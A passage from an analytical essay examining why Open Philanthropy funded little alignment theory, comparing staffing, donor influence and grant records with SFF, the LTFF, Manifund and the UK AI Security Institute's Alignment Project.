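A non-expert team could fund a field with tolerable results if half the proposals were good. But if only one in ten were good, six out of seven of the team's grants would go to bad proposals, so a high bar would make sense. An expert would more than triple the success rate in that weaker field. So even if the staff were right that progress was rare, their lack of expertise made funding agency research look worse than it needed to.

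Staff gave the same two reasons, in almost the same words, for flagging the design of more transparent language models, even though applicants in that area had to plan to build a working model. The flag was therefore not aimed at theory as such. All three flagged areas are ambitious, and in all of them it is hard to tell early whether a project is succeeding. This suggests that staff were wary of research with slow feedback, which includes most agent foundations work but also some engineering.

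### How far to trust reasons written for applicants

Open Philanthropy's staff wrote down their reasons while they were choosing grants. This record is valuable because most explanations of a funder's behaviour come from outsiders. But the staff were writing to steer researchers towards some subjects and away from others, so they did not need to explain every omission, and they gave no reason for leaving out the theory of debate.

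They also had reason to be polite. A team that only thought the field was going nowhere might still have written "We may be unable to judge your proposal" because it was kinder. But a funder gains little prestige by admitting that its evaluators may not understand a subject. If a team that lacked the expertise had a 60% chance of making this admission, and a merely sceptical team had a 20% chance, the admission would favour the expertise variant by three to one. These figures are guesses, but the true ratio is probably of that order.

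The staff kept the remark about their limited expertise nearly word for word in all three warnings, so the three admissions look like one general statement and should count only once. They rewrote the remark about progress for new approaches to superintelligence, saying that the topic had "failed to make clear progress", especially on methods efficient enough to compete with current ones. This suggests that they had thought about the record of at least one area separately.

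The flag could also have caused a shortage of good agency proposals that then seemed to justify it. The staff had told theorists who could work on either agency or rare misbehaviour to choose rare misbehaviour. If few good agency proposals arrived, the staff could not tell whether the field had few good ideas or its more flexible researchers had followed this advice. They partly offset this problem by asking people to have a low bar for sending in a summary.

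### Muehlhauser's account of comparative advantage

In November 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, tried to correct what he saw as common misconceptions about its grants. He wrote that the organisation had limited money, staff and knowledge, and that many useful activities were impossible for it or did not suit its comparative advantages. He said it turned down most opportunities, often because it was not the right funder or had other priorities that quarter, even though it thought the work was good.

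Muehlhauser also warned that a refusal revealed nothing about the reason for it, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. This warning applies to anyone who treats a rejected theory proposal as proof of hostility to theory, and equally to the funder's defenders who assume that each refusal followed careful study. Outsiders cannot check how often the guesses are wrong.

These remarks support the capacity explanation, especially the version in which other funders were better placed. Muehlhauser said that his colleagues advised more than 20 other donors and, in the previous year, had helped move tens of millions of dollars from sources other than Good Ventures toward work on global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025) likewise describes 2024 as the year the organization began supporting other funders on a large scale.

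However, Muehlhauser was not on the technical AI safety team, and most of his examples came from policy. He did not say that alignment theory was better left to others, so his statement could have come from a funder that doubted theory or from one that had never considered it.

The 2025 call is slight evidence against the idea that staff relied on smaller funders to support theory. Staff gave applicants a list of six other sources of money, including programmes at Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Foresight Institute, but not SFF, the LTFF or Manifund. They also directed applicants to Schmidt Sciences in the section on rare misbehaviour. Staff may have sent theorists to the smaller funders privately, but if they had deliberately left theory to those funders, they would have had good reason to name them in the call.

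Muehlhauser also acknowledged that the other donors declined most of the recommendations, though the grantees often ended up with funding. So even if Open Philanthropy did recommend theorists to other donors, a recommendation did not guarantee them funding.

One exchange under his statement bears directly on theory. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded ARC before and would do so again, depending on how much more money ARC could use. Another participant recalled that ARC had avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of a conflict of interest. If so, the lack of an identifiable grant to ARC between 2023 and 2025 may partly reflect ARC's own choice, and is not clear evidence that the funder had lost interest.

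### Habryka's reply and the influence of Good Ventures

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, replied that Muehlhauser had understated how much depended on Good Ventures. In his account, Good Ventures had once approved nearly everything that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended, so a refusal usually reflected the staff's own view of a project. That had changed over the previous year or two, he said, and researchers now needed to know what Good Ventures would fund, because it provided at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced and the other donors were unreliable.

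Habryka added that staff might start to misjudge projects on which Good Ventures had strong opinions, because repeatedly disagreeing with their main donor would have bad consequences. If so, a donor's preference could appear in the records as an ordinary staff judgement.

Muehlhauser disputed the 95% figure, particularly for his own team, and said that staff had always disagreed about which grants were good enough. Other donors gave over $100 million through Open Philanthropy in 2024. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, which would make the other donors' share roughly 14%. He would have put their share lower, because he excluded money that donors would have given without Open Philanthropy's advice. Good Ventures provided most of the money by either calculation, so its preferences mattered to any field that relied on Open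 Philanthropy.

Habryka developed the argument in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast with Timothy Telleen-Lawton. He said that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, a project's risk to the donor's reputation had to be obviously low, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined an interview but sent a written response. Habryka also had a personal stake, since Lightcone was among the organisations that could no longer get money from Good Ventures.

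### Whether Good Ventures withdrew from alignment theory

In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of subjects, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and did not reflect the value of the work. Its leaders had taken on more subjects than they had time and energy to engage with.

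Good Ventures did not publish a list of the subjects. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a contributor from the research group Rethink Priorities named farmed invertebrates and wild animals, and guessed that research on digital sentience had also lost funding. Open Philanthropy's chief executive confirmed that Good Ventures did not plan to fund research on whether digital minds deserve moral consideration. Others mentioned gene editing and parts of the rationalist community, the network around LessWrong that discusses reasoning and AI risk.

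There is no evidence that alignment theory was on the list. The closest evidence is a remark by Habryka, who named MIRI and research on decision theory among the unusual projects that had attracted other major donors to the field, and worried that such work would wither. But he said he did not know everything Good Ventures had dropped. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open again to supporting research on digital minds and to considering a wider range of work on AI policy and the long-term future. Open Philanthropy did not mention alignment theory when it announced this, as one would expect if Good Ventures had never excluded it.

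Donor preference could still have affected theorists through their ties to the rationalist community. Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that he no longer wanted to be responsible for that community, even if supporting it did some good on balance. He objected when people reduced his reasons to public relations, and said that attention, stress and political influence were also limited. Many agent foundations researchers publish on LessWrong or came to the subject through MIRI. A grantmaker might reasonably have expected that a grant to one of them would need more explaining to Good Ventures than a grant to a professor in Texas.

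This possibility can explain the grants only to a limited extent. Timaeus and PIBBSS both received money in early 2025, after the narrowing, and both have close ties to the same community. Moskovitz also said in 2024 that he wanted to give AI safety more of his attention. Most importantly, the change in the donor's attitude came too late to explain most of the period. Habryka dated it to mid-2023 at the earliest, but the last large grant to MIRI was in 2020, and staff wrote the first deep-learning call in 2021.

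## Staffing records: who was available to judge theory grants

Someone at Open Philanthropy had to find a theory grant and argue for it before Good Ventures could accept or refuse it. Between 2021 and late 2024, the technical AI safety team seems to have had at most two full-time grantmakers, and for part of that time it had none.

### The team from 2015 to 2026

| Period | Who chose technical grants | Experience relevant to theory |
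|---|---|---|
| 2015 to about 2019 | Daniel Dewey | Had worked with MIRI and spent about 100 hours studying its agenda |
| About 2019 to 2021 | Dewey and Catherine Olsson, later managed by Nick Beckstead, with Asya Bergal half-time | Dewey's, plus Beckstead's leadership of the 2016 review |
| 2021 to October 2022 | Holden Karnofsky (larger grants) and Bergal (smaller ones) | Karnofsky's long public exchanges with MIRI |
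| October 2022 to October 2023 | Ajeya Cotra | Forecasting and conceptual work on AI risk |
| October 2023 to late 2024 | Cotra and Max Nadeau | Nadeau's research on interpretability |
| Late 2025 | Three grantmakers, including Nadeau and Jake Mendel | Mendel's work in mathematics |
| From January 2026 | Matt MacDermott and Aidan Ewart also joined | MacDermott's doctorate in computer science |

A footnote in *New roles on my team* gives most of the early history. Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead left for other jobs in 2021, and for a time nobody led the programme. Karnofsky handled the larger grants until he moved on to other work. Bergal handled the smaller ones, including those from the 2021 call for deep-learning projects, until she began working full-time on capacity building.

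Cotra, who had been a researcher at Open Philanthropy, began making grants in October 2022. She spent her first months on groups that had lost FTX funding and turned to ordinary grantmaking only in late January 2023. When Nadeau joined her in October 2023, the capacity-building team had eight people, and the biosecurity and AI governance teams had five each.

Cotra wrote that a well-staffed team would know the most promising 5% to 30% of people in its field and give real thought to a large share of plausible applicants. She said her team was "absolutely nowhere near" that. It had not had time to open application forms or to get to know academics who might work on safety. She spent most of her grant time renewing old commitments and considering people whom existing advisers had referred, so a theorist those advisers didn't know had little chance of reaching her.

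She was also wary of funding new organisations with young founders, partly because nobody senior had time to work out a policy on them. So Open Philanthropy might have thought well of Timaeus's research in 2023 and still been slow to fund the organisation.

In 2024 Cotra decided to focus on tracking AI capabilities. She has since moved to METR, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in Open Philanthropy's review of 2024 that a search for a senior outsider with long experience in technical AI safety had failed. Peter Favaloro, who had worked on how to divide money between causes, took over late in 2024.

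### The 2023 advertisement for a specialist

In its 2023 hiring round, Open Philanthropy advertised for a senior grantmaker who would specialise in one subfield of technical safety. It gave three examples: interpretability, adversarial attacks and defences, and theoretical alignment research that "aims to formally describe and address misalignment". Applicants could propose another subfield if they could argue that it had promising research. The post paid about $189,000 a year.

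Cotra was therefore open to hiring a theorist, but a specialist in any of the three would have satisfied the advertisement.

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have hired anyone for theory in that round. *AMA* (2023), a public question session with six staff members, reported that the team's roles had attracted 53 applicants partway through the round, about half as many as the governance roles. Staff said that technical people willing to make grants full-time were hard to find, and that AI companies paid more. One of them, Eli Rose, thought the hiring bar had probably been somewhat too high. In his experience, his team would have hired nobody without the best one to three candidates in a round.

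Jake Mendel, who joined Open Philanthropy in November 2024, was the closest thing it had to a theory specialist. He had a master's degree in mathematics from Cambridge and had been a research scientist at Apollo Research, according to his Coefficient Giving staff profile, *Jake Mendel*. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, he recalled that he had previously spent most of his time on "wacky theory math ideas". He was the only candidate left when Open Philanthropy offered him the job, and the organisation told him it had nobody else to ask.

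A fellow grantmaker replied that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory. This colleague said Mendel had improved those sections of the 2025 call, attracted better proposals and suggested projects others would not have thought of. He could evaluate proposals in these areas faster and was more comfortable defending them to others.

This is the best evidence for the expertise variant of the capacity explanation, because it describes what changed when someone with the missing knowledge arrived. The dates also fit. Timaeus received its two grants in January 2025, the call that starred low-probability estimation opened in February, and Scott Aaronson received his grant in May. But the Timaeus grants came so soon after Mendel started that colleagues may already have been considering them. His colleague was also writing to encourage applications,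 and grouped theory with interpretability, which received far more money. Even so, the colleague's admission to knowing these areas much less well than Mendel did is probably true, because it was unflattering to make.

The other staff whose backgrounds are public had less to do with theory. Nadeau had studied the interpretability of image and language models, according to Coefficient Giving's *Max Nadeau*. The team's two current directors both trained in economics, according to their Coefficient Giving profiles, *Peter Favaloro* and *Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan*. They can approve a mathematical project, but someone has to explain its merits to them.

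MacDermott came from LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, and has a doctorate from Imperial College London (Coefficient Giving profile, *Matt MacDermott*). Ewart had been an Anthropic Fellow and an undergraduate at Bristol (Coefficient Giving profile, *Aidan Ewart*). Neither profile mentions alignment theory, though both are only a sentence or two long. Mendel is now in a group working on short-timelines projects, according to his profile, so the technical team may have less of his time.

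Agent foundations gained much less from Mendel's arrival than the theory of neural networks did. He helped write the 2025 call, which marked questions about agency as high-bar, partly for lack of expertise. The team knew enough mathematics to assess singular learning theory but evidently still wasn't confident about judging work on idealised agents.

### What an hour of a grantmaker's time was worth

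In late 2025 Coefficient Giving told job applicants that its three technical grantmakers expected to give away more than $130 million that year. That averages about $43 million per grantmaker, or about $24,000 per working hour, assuming a 1,800-hour year.

| Time spent | Money moved in that time, on average | A sum of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | $60,000 | The LTFF's average grant in 2025 |
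| 3.3 hours | $80,000 | The grant for Ben Levinstein's research |
| 20 hours | $480,000 | |
| 69 hours | $1.65 million | Aaronson's grant |
| 100 hours | $2.4 million | |

In the time Dewey spent studying MIRI, a grantmaker would therefore move $2.4 million on average, far more than one theorist normally needs. On these figures, a grantmaker who spent more than a few hours on a grant for one salary would fall behind.

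But the average exaggerates what the team would have lost. A grantmaker's year includes some very large renewals that take little time per dollar, and nobody would drop those to make time for decision theory. Suppose a grantmaker spends 300 hours renewing $30 million of grants and the other 1,500 hours finding $13 million of new ones. The renewals move $100,000 an hour and the new grants about $9,000. Taking 100 hours from the search for new grants would therefore reduce grants by about $900,000, not the $2.4 million that the average implies. Good Ventures also keeps that money and can give it away later, so the loss is whatever good the delay prevents.

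A grantmaker also has to learn a field only once. If 100 hours of study led to ten theory grants of $150,000 each, and each grant took another ten hours, the grantmaker would move $1.5 million in 200 hours. That is $7,500 an hour, slightly less than the $9,000 an hour for other new grants. The staff should have been willing to study theory and make these grants if they thought a dollar for theory did about a fifth more good than a dollar for the alternatives.

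A shortage of staff time can therefore explain why Open Philanthropy turned away individual theorists who wanted one or two years' salary. It is a weaker explanation for why no one on staff studied the field and made a batch of grants, or gave a budget to someone who already knew it. Staff who rejected those options to save time must also have thought that theory was no better per dollar than what they were already funding, and perhaps much worse.

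Someone who already understood agent foundations could skip the 100 hours of study and make the same ten grants, awarding $15,000 per hour of work. The team was short of hours partly because it lacked this expertise, which made theory grants slow to judge.

### Evidence that staff numbers were not the main limit

Open Philanthropy did not fund theory generously in the years when it had the most staff. Its technical giving was higher in 2022 and 2023, after the team had shrunk. The team of 2020 and 2021 also knew more about agent foundations than any later one, because it included both Dewey and Beckstead, who had seen the field's best arguments. Yet the call that Beckstead and Bergal wrote in 2021 covered only deep learning. It is unlikely that this was because the team lacked time or didn't know the field.

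After the team that designed the 2021 call around experiments broke up, Bergal was left to deal with the grants from the call. What little staff time remained in 2022 therefore went partly to that work, and the focus on experiments continued without anyone having to decide against theory again.

Cotra's team had strong preferences of its own. In *AMA*, she expected well over half the value of the projects funded in 2023 to come from evidence that AI models had dangerous capabilities or that ordinary training could make them misaligned. Her recruiting post listed four open research questions, all about experiments. One was whether assistance games, a theoretical approach in which an AI system is uncertain what people want and has to learn it from them, could inspire *empirical* work on language models.

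In 2024 the team spent roughly $25 million, about half of its giving that year, on better benchmarks for AI agents. Two grantmakers could evidently run a large programme when they thought the subject urgent. They had good reasons for choosing benchmarks, which governments and AI companies soon used to measure whether models could help with cyberattacks or creating pandemics. But in deciding that benchmarks mattered most, they left almost nothing for theory.

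Berger conceded that Open Philanthropy should have expanded its technical giving earlier, and blamed the difficulty of hiring qualified senior people and "disappointment with the returns" to past technical safety spending. The disappointment would have made the hiring problem worse, because an organisation that is disappointed with a programme will not try as hard to staff it. He didn't name the grants that had disappointed him, so we can't tell whether he meant those to MIRI. He was optimistic because AI models had become capable enough for researchers to test predictions about risk by experiment, and he planned the expansion with such experiments in mind.

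Favaloro reported a scarcity of excellent "shovel-ready" projects before the 2025 call, when describing a deliberate attempt to find out what the team was missing. This is the most direct challenge to the capacity explanation, because more staff would have made little difference if good projects were that scarce.

Later events make this look too pessimistic. Within about a year the team had opened a call, tripled in size and roughly tripled its grants, and Mendel reported that the spread of value per dollar had stayed about the same. Either many good projects had existed all along or researchers produced them once somebody asked. Much of the possible supply of theory was probably not "shovel-ready", to use Favaloro's word. A mathematician who has never considered working on alignment does not have a project ready to fund, and neither do three theorists who might start a group if offered money.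 A search for finished proposals would have missed them.

### Theory's share before and after the team grew

Theory's share of the money showed no clear trend from 2022 to 2025. The table below compares that share with the size of the team, using the middle definition of theory. The public records used here give no dates for the shutdown contest and Levinstein grants. The table assigns both to 2023 and 2024, when theory's share was low, so the figure for those years is as high as it could be.

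| Years | Full-time technical grantmakers | Theory grants | Share of technical giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None until October, then one | $1.5 million | 6% |
| 2023 and 2024 | One, then two | $0.16 million at most | 0.2% at most |
| 2025 | Three by late in the year | $3.2 million | 2% |

After the team grew, theory's share was at least nine times what it had been in 2023 and 2024, but only a third of what it had been in 2022. Across those three years combined, the share was 1.7%, almost the same as after the team grew.

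The choice greatly affects the odds. Under the illustrative probabilities given earlier for a team with one new theorist, a rising share is four times as likely if the staff had lacked time or expertise as if they were sceptical, and the ratio is reversed for a flat share.

One reason to prefer 2023 and 2024 as the baseline is that it is unclear how much of ARC's larger 2022 grant paid for theory. But if ARC was declining Open Philanthropy's money in those years, they look unusually bad. The remarks of Mendel's colleague are a better guide than the percentages, because the colleague at least addressed what would have happened without Mendel.

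### Alexander's question about SFF

In spring 2026, Luke Muehlhauser appealed for more people to apply to Coefficient Giving's AI teams. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and wrote that when the organisation hired one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have directed usually sat in an account for another year. The appeal drew too few applicants, so he extended the deadline to 24 May.

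The writer Scott Alexander, an occasional SFF evaluator, found this hard to understand. He named five organisations, including METR, Apollo and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. SFF's temporary evaluators look into applicants for a month or two and then move millions of dollars on common-sense grounds. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if judging grants is too difficult for it to work, SFF is doing harm and should stop.

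Muehlhauser answered partly with the reasons, described earlier, why a good organisation may still be short of money. He also said he knew discouraging things about some of SFF's grantees and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have chosen them. He added that most of the new staff time would go to developing strategy and creating new organisations, which takes far longer than answering applications. As far as he knew, SFF did almost nothing except answer applications.

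Alexander's dilemma leaves out the possibility that SFF's grants could do good overall but less per dollar than Coefficient Giving expects from its own money, even if it has to spend that money a year later. His five examples were also not the best choices since, as another participant pointed out, Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of them, most within the past year.

But SFF shows that a funder can work around a shortage of staff. Its twelve evaluators moved $35 million in 2025. If each worked 150 hours, which is a guess, they moved about $19,000 an hour, close to the $24,000 average for Coefficient Giving's full-time technical staff. A funder with too few grantmakers could have hired two or three theorists for a month each year and followed their advice on how to spend a small budget. Coefficient Giving has since accepted a version of this idea. Its grant to Resolution includes a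 small budget for passing money on to other alignment researchers.

Muehlhauser's reasons are less convincing for agent foundations than for Alexander's five organisations. Two of them, wanting to rely less on Coefficient Giving and asking for more money too soon after the last award, can't apply to a theorist who has never had a grant from it. The other two are the queue and the funding bar, and a queue might delay a theorist for a year but is unlikely to explain the five years from 2020 to 2025. Most likely, either staff judged this research to be below the bar, or nobody looked at it and many theorists never applied. Muehlhauser leads the governance team, so he may not know which of these was more common.

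He said that the shift towards creating organisations had forced his own team to close its open call. If the technical team does the same, a theorist who needs one salary will have to wait until somebody decides that their subject is a gap worth filling, while a theorist with a plan for a large organisation will be in a much better position than before.

### Large theory grants from a team still short of staff

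In the summer of 2026, Resolution received $160 million six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient Giving. Even if three people had worked on nothing else for those six weeks, they would have given out about $220,000 per hour of work each, nine times the technical team's average in 2025. Coefficient Giving approved Jacob Tsimerman's $10 million 12 days after the first conversation.

By then, Coefficient Giving had sped up its approvals. It says a typical grant now needs the active agreement of only one person besides the investigator. It had also recruited, and the technical team had begun to offer fellowships in which junior people help lead investigations, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. But it still described staff time as its main constraint. So a shortage of staff did not stop it from funding theory when the sums were large and it already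 knew some of the founders.

This fits the idea that theory had taken a lot of staff time because theorists worked alone or in small groups. When Resolution launched, it aimed to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and an investigator could examine a whole portfolio of theory at once. Another explanation fits equally well. Resolution's founders argued that theory had become more promising because AI models could now do serious mathematics, and cited the disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Grantmakers who had doubted theory because it was slow might have changed their minds for the same reason, regardless of staffing.

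## Other funders compared: what they backed and how they chose

Other funders considered many of the same theorists as Open Philanthropy but had different evaluators and usually much less money, so their choices help show which features of Open Philanthropy mattered. In 2025 SFF recommended about $1.9 million for agent foundations and Timaeus, or 6.7% of the roughly $29 million that *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts as AI funding. Open Philanthropy's grants to Aaronson and Timaeus made up about 0.9% of its AI safety spending that year. Both funders' AI totals include policy work.

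### How SFF turns opinions into grants

SFF calls its evaluators recommenders. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the 2025 round worked as follows:

1. An applicant could ask for a Speculation Grant, which SFF awards before the round is finished. Approval guaranteed that the recommenders could evaluate the full application.
2. Each recommender stated how much good further money would do for each applicant at different levels of funding. They discussed their answers and revised them.
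3. Jaan Tallinn, the funder, stated in the same way how much he valued deferring to each recommender.
4. Software combined the two sets of judgements into proposed grants, and Tallinn could adjust them before settling the amounts.

This method helps projects that divide opinion. Suppose one recommender gives a theory project nine points out of ten, two others give it zero, and all three give a rival project five. The rival has the higher average, five to three. But if Tallinn lets each recommender direct some of the money, the first recommender's share goes to the theory project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) confirms that the system is meant to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. At Open Philanthropy, an enthusiast must also persuade a senior colleague.

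SFF also divides its recommenders into groups. In 2024 and 2025, six people sat on a Main Track, three on a Freedom Track and three on a Fairness Track. All three groups could consider any eligible application, and a fourth set of recommendations came from averaging everyone's judgements. SFF publishes what each group recommended but gives no reasons, and it describes nearly every grant as "general support".

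### What happened when SFF changed its evaluators

In 2025 SFF recommended seven grants for agent foundations, totalling $1.67 million. The largest was $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program. SFF also recommended $258,000 for John Wentworth, an independent researcher who studies how agents form abstractions, and $230,000 for his collaborator David Lorell. The other four were two grants totalling $244,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network, $202,000 for James Payor and $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. Open Philanthropy's identifiable grants in the same field came to $155,000 over four years.

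SFF had given much less to agent foundations a year earlier. Its 2024 list contains one grant clearly in the field, $103,000 for Eisenstat, or 0.5% of the round. The table shows how much of each group's money went to the field.

| Group of evaluators | Share for agent foundations, 2024 | Share for agent foundations, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 0% | 4.2% |
| Freedom Track | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| Fairness Track | 0% | 0% |
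| Average of all evaluators | 0% | 9.5% |

The Main Track changed most between 2024 and 2025, and so did its membership. Its members included Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd and Deger Turan in 2024, and Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, in 2025. The Freedom Track supported the field in both years, and the two members whose names are public, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, served in both.

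SFF lists only the applicants it supported, so more theorists may have applied in 2025 than in 2024. The whole round was also 80% larger. But Eisenstat was a candidate in both years, and the Main Track recommended nothing for his programme in 2024 and $251,000 in 2025. He may have written a better application or asked for more, but the simplest explanation is that the new evaluators thought more highly of the research.

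They may have been better informed or more partial, and Li's study of reviewers at the National Institutes of Health suggests that people close to a field tend to be both. Half of Eisenstat's grant also passes through MIRI. But the Main Track recommended only $46,000 for MIRI itself, while the Freedom Track recommended $1.56 million, so Bourgon and Soares do not seem to have steered much money to their own institute. They may have taken no part in that decision.

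Timaeus had the opposite experience. In 2024 all of its $343,000 came from the Main Track. In 2025 the Main Track recommended only $80,000 for it, while the Freedom Track recommended $195,000.

These reversals make it easier to believe that one or two appointments at Open Philanthropy could have changed its record on agent foundations, as both the expertise variant and the blind-spot explanation predict. Scepticism can account for this too, because a sceptic would expect people from MIRI to like research in MIRI's tradition. The average of all twelve evaluators is harder for a sceptic to dismiss. Under it, 9.5% of the money went to the field, a larger share than under any single track, although the total was only $3.6 million and a few grants made the difference.

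### Small grants at the LTFF and Manifund

At the LTFF, one part-time manager investigated each application and colleagues then voted on it. Many capable people will judge grants for ten hours a week but not full-time, so the fund could draw on researchers whom Open Philanthropy would have struggled to hire. But assessing a candidate for a part-time role takes as long as assessing one for a full-time role, and part-time managers tend to leave sooner.

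The LTFF's grants averaged about $43,000 over the fund's history, roughly what a theorist needs for several months. A bad grant of that size does little damage, and a manager who already knows the subject can judge a proposal quickly.

A Manifund regrantor can make a grant without winning a vote. The thirteen regrantors of 2025 gave away an average of about $154,000 each, so one could pay a theorist for a year but not support a research group for long. Regrantors funded the start of Timaeus before it had any results of its own, and they did not need a committee to agree that singular learning theory was promising.

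### Why the smaller funders chose theory

The smaller funders might have rated theory highly, found it cheap, or stepped in because Open Philanthropy had left. The dates suggest that Open Philanthropy's departure doesn't fully explain their funding. The LTFF gave MIRI $100,000 in 2020, at about the same time as Open Philanthropy gave it $7.7 million, so the LTFF was not filling a gap. SFF recommended very little for agent foundations in its 2024 round, although Open Philanthropy had made no large grant in the field for four years. If SFF had mainly wanted to replace Open Philanthropy's funding, its support should have come sooner.

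SFF was also too small to replace Open Philanthropy at the start. It distributed $5 million in 2020 and $20 million in 2021, according to a copy of its home page on Longterm Wiki.

Cost probably mattered more. SFF's seven agent foundations grants in 2025 averaged $238,000, well below its overall average of about $400,000. None of them depended on matching donations, whereas three-quarters of the sum recommended for Timaeus did. But plenty of cheap projects apply to SFF, so low cost can't explain why its evaluators picked these seven.

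The remaining factor, the evaluators' opinion of the research, is hard to infer from the grants because SFF asks what the next dollar would do, and that depends on what others have already funded. Suppose evaluators at both funders value the first million dollars for a group testing AI models at ten points, the second million at four, and the first million for a theory group at six. If Open Philanthropy gives the testing group its first million, SFF is then right to choose theory, even though the two funders agree about the value of each grant. SFF's grants therefore show that its evaluators preferred funding theory to adding money to experiments Open Philanthropy was already supporting, but not that SFF would have made the same choice with Open Philanthropy's budget.

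### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched a larger fund for outside researchers in July 2025. The fund, called the Alignment Project, started with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. The total had reached £27 million (about $36 million) by the time UK AISI published *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) and that projects usually receive £50,000 to £1 million.

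UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* orders its research areas roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, not by importance. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the first four as information theory and cryptography, computational complexity theory, economic theory and game theory, and probabilistic methods. UK AISI also told applicants that it had deliberately chosen areas "that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". This is the clearest statement from any large funder that others were neglecting something, but it applies to the whole list, including cognitive science, and doesn't mention Open Philanthropy.

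Geoffrey Irving, then UK AISI's chief scientist, explained why he values theory in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He described three ways to study superintelligent systems before they exist: train the strongest models possible and watch them, as AI companies do; design small experiments around an obstacle expected later; or write down a mathematical model of the future system. He gave debate as an example of what the first method misses. Current experiments do not capture what a superintelligent debater would do, because today's models manage only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy decays, while people can argue for hours. Reed, who conducted the interview, reports that Irving considers theory dramatically underexplored because companies have done so well by tinkering.

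#### How reviewers chose the projects

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage application process. Applicants first sent an outline with a problem statement of up to 500 words. Staff judged whether each idea was relevant, feasible and original, whether it would produce something usable, and whether the team could deliver it. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions, and 101 reached the second stage.

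Each shortlisted applicant then had about four weeks to improve the proposal with an assigned research sponsor. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sponsors did not sit on the final panel, which reduced the risk that they would favour proposals they had helped to write. Each backer could score applications by its own criteria. About one in thirteen applicants received funding.

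Some of the Alignment Project's advisers are theorists. Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley and Andrea Lincoln of Boston University told UK AISI that provable guarantees are the right kind of answer when a system may be under attack or under strong pressure to find loopholes. Another adviser, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, a largely experimental group.

#### How much of the money went to theory

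The announcement of the 60 grants gives no total for theory, and only one of its three examples is mainly theoretical. In that project, Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are using the economics of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems, partly by deciding what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution, which would make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce. The nonprofit LawZero is building an AI system with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them.

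Under the middle definition used earlier, Open Philanthropy gave $4.88 million to theory from 2022 to 2025. The Alignment Project would match that by giving theory 13.5% of its money, or about eight projects of average size. Given its list of topics, it very probably gave at least that much.

The fund was also large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the publication's main funder, had given around $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Even the fund's original £15 million, about $20 million, was well above that, though the estimate covers a narrower category than Open Philanthropy's own total for technical safety.

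#### What the Alignment Project implies for each explanation

The response weakens Favaloro's claim that excellent projects were scarce. A few months after Open Philanthropy's 2025 call closed, Irving (2025) counted about 100 very promising applications. Many came from people outside AI safety, though not all of them were theorists. A call organised by academic discipline could reach these people more easily than one organised around machine learning.

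It also shows that a funder that wanted experts to judge theory could assemble them within a few months. Open Philanthropy's lack of expertise was therefore a real obstacle but a fixable one, and a full account has to explain why nobody fixed it sooner.

UK AISI's choice to fund theorists is weaker evidence against scepticism about theory than one might expect. Its alignment team believed in theory before it read any applications, and it wrote the list of topics, so the choice is not an independent verdict on the theorists' work. But it is good evidence that well-informed people disagreed with Open Philanthropy's ranking. OpenAI's contribution adds little to this evidence, because the company did not change the selection process. In explaining its contribution, OpenAI argued that AI companies have no special advantage in many kinds of inquiry, and that outside theorists could matter most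 if today's leading methods stop working as systems improve.

Agent foundations gained less from UK AISI's funding than theory in general did. UK AISI required applicants to belong to a university, nonprofit or company, and normally paid them monthly in arrears once they had met agreed milestones. A theorist working alone on a problem that may take years would struggle to meet either condition, and would still need funding from SFF or a regrantor.

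### Whether Open Philanthropy delegated theory to others

Open Philanthropy handed some of its grantmaking to others. *Grantmaking*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how FAR.AI uses a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to support academics and independent researchers. FAR.AI, too, has limited time to evaluate proposals, so it considers only people whom established experts nominate.

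The four grants that FAR.AI lists are all close to experimental machine learning. One tests ways to explain the decisions of programs that play chess and Go better than people, and the other three concern attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Open Philanthropy delegated about two and a half times as much money to this programme as it gave in four years to theory under the middle definition. A shortage of staff time can't explain why it made no similar arrangement for theorists. Staff may have seen no suitable host, since FAR.AI was an established organisation and agent foundations had no comparable organisation after MIRI changed direction.

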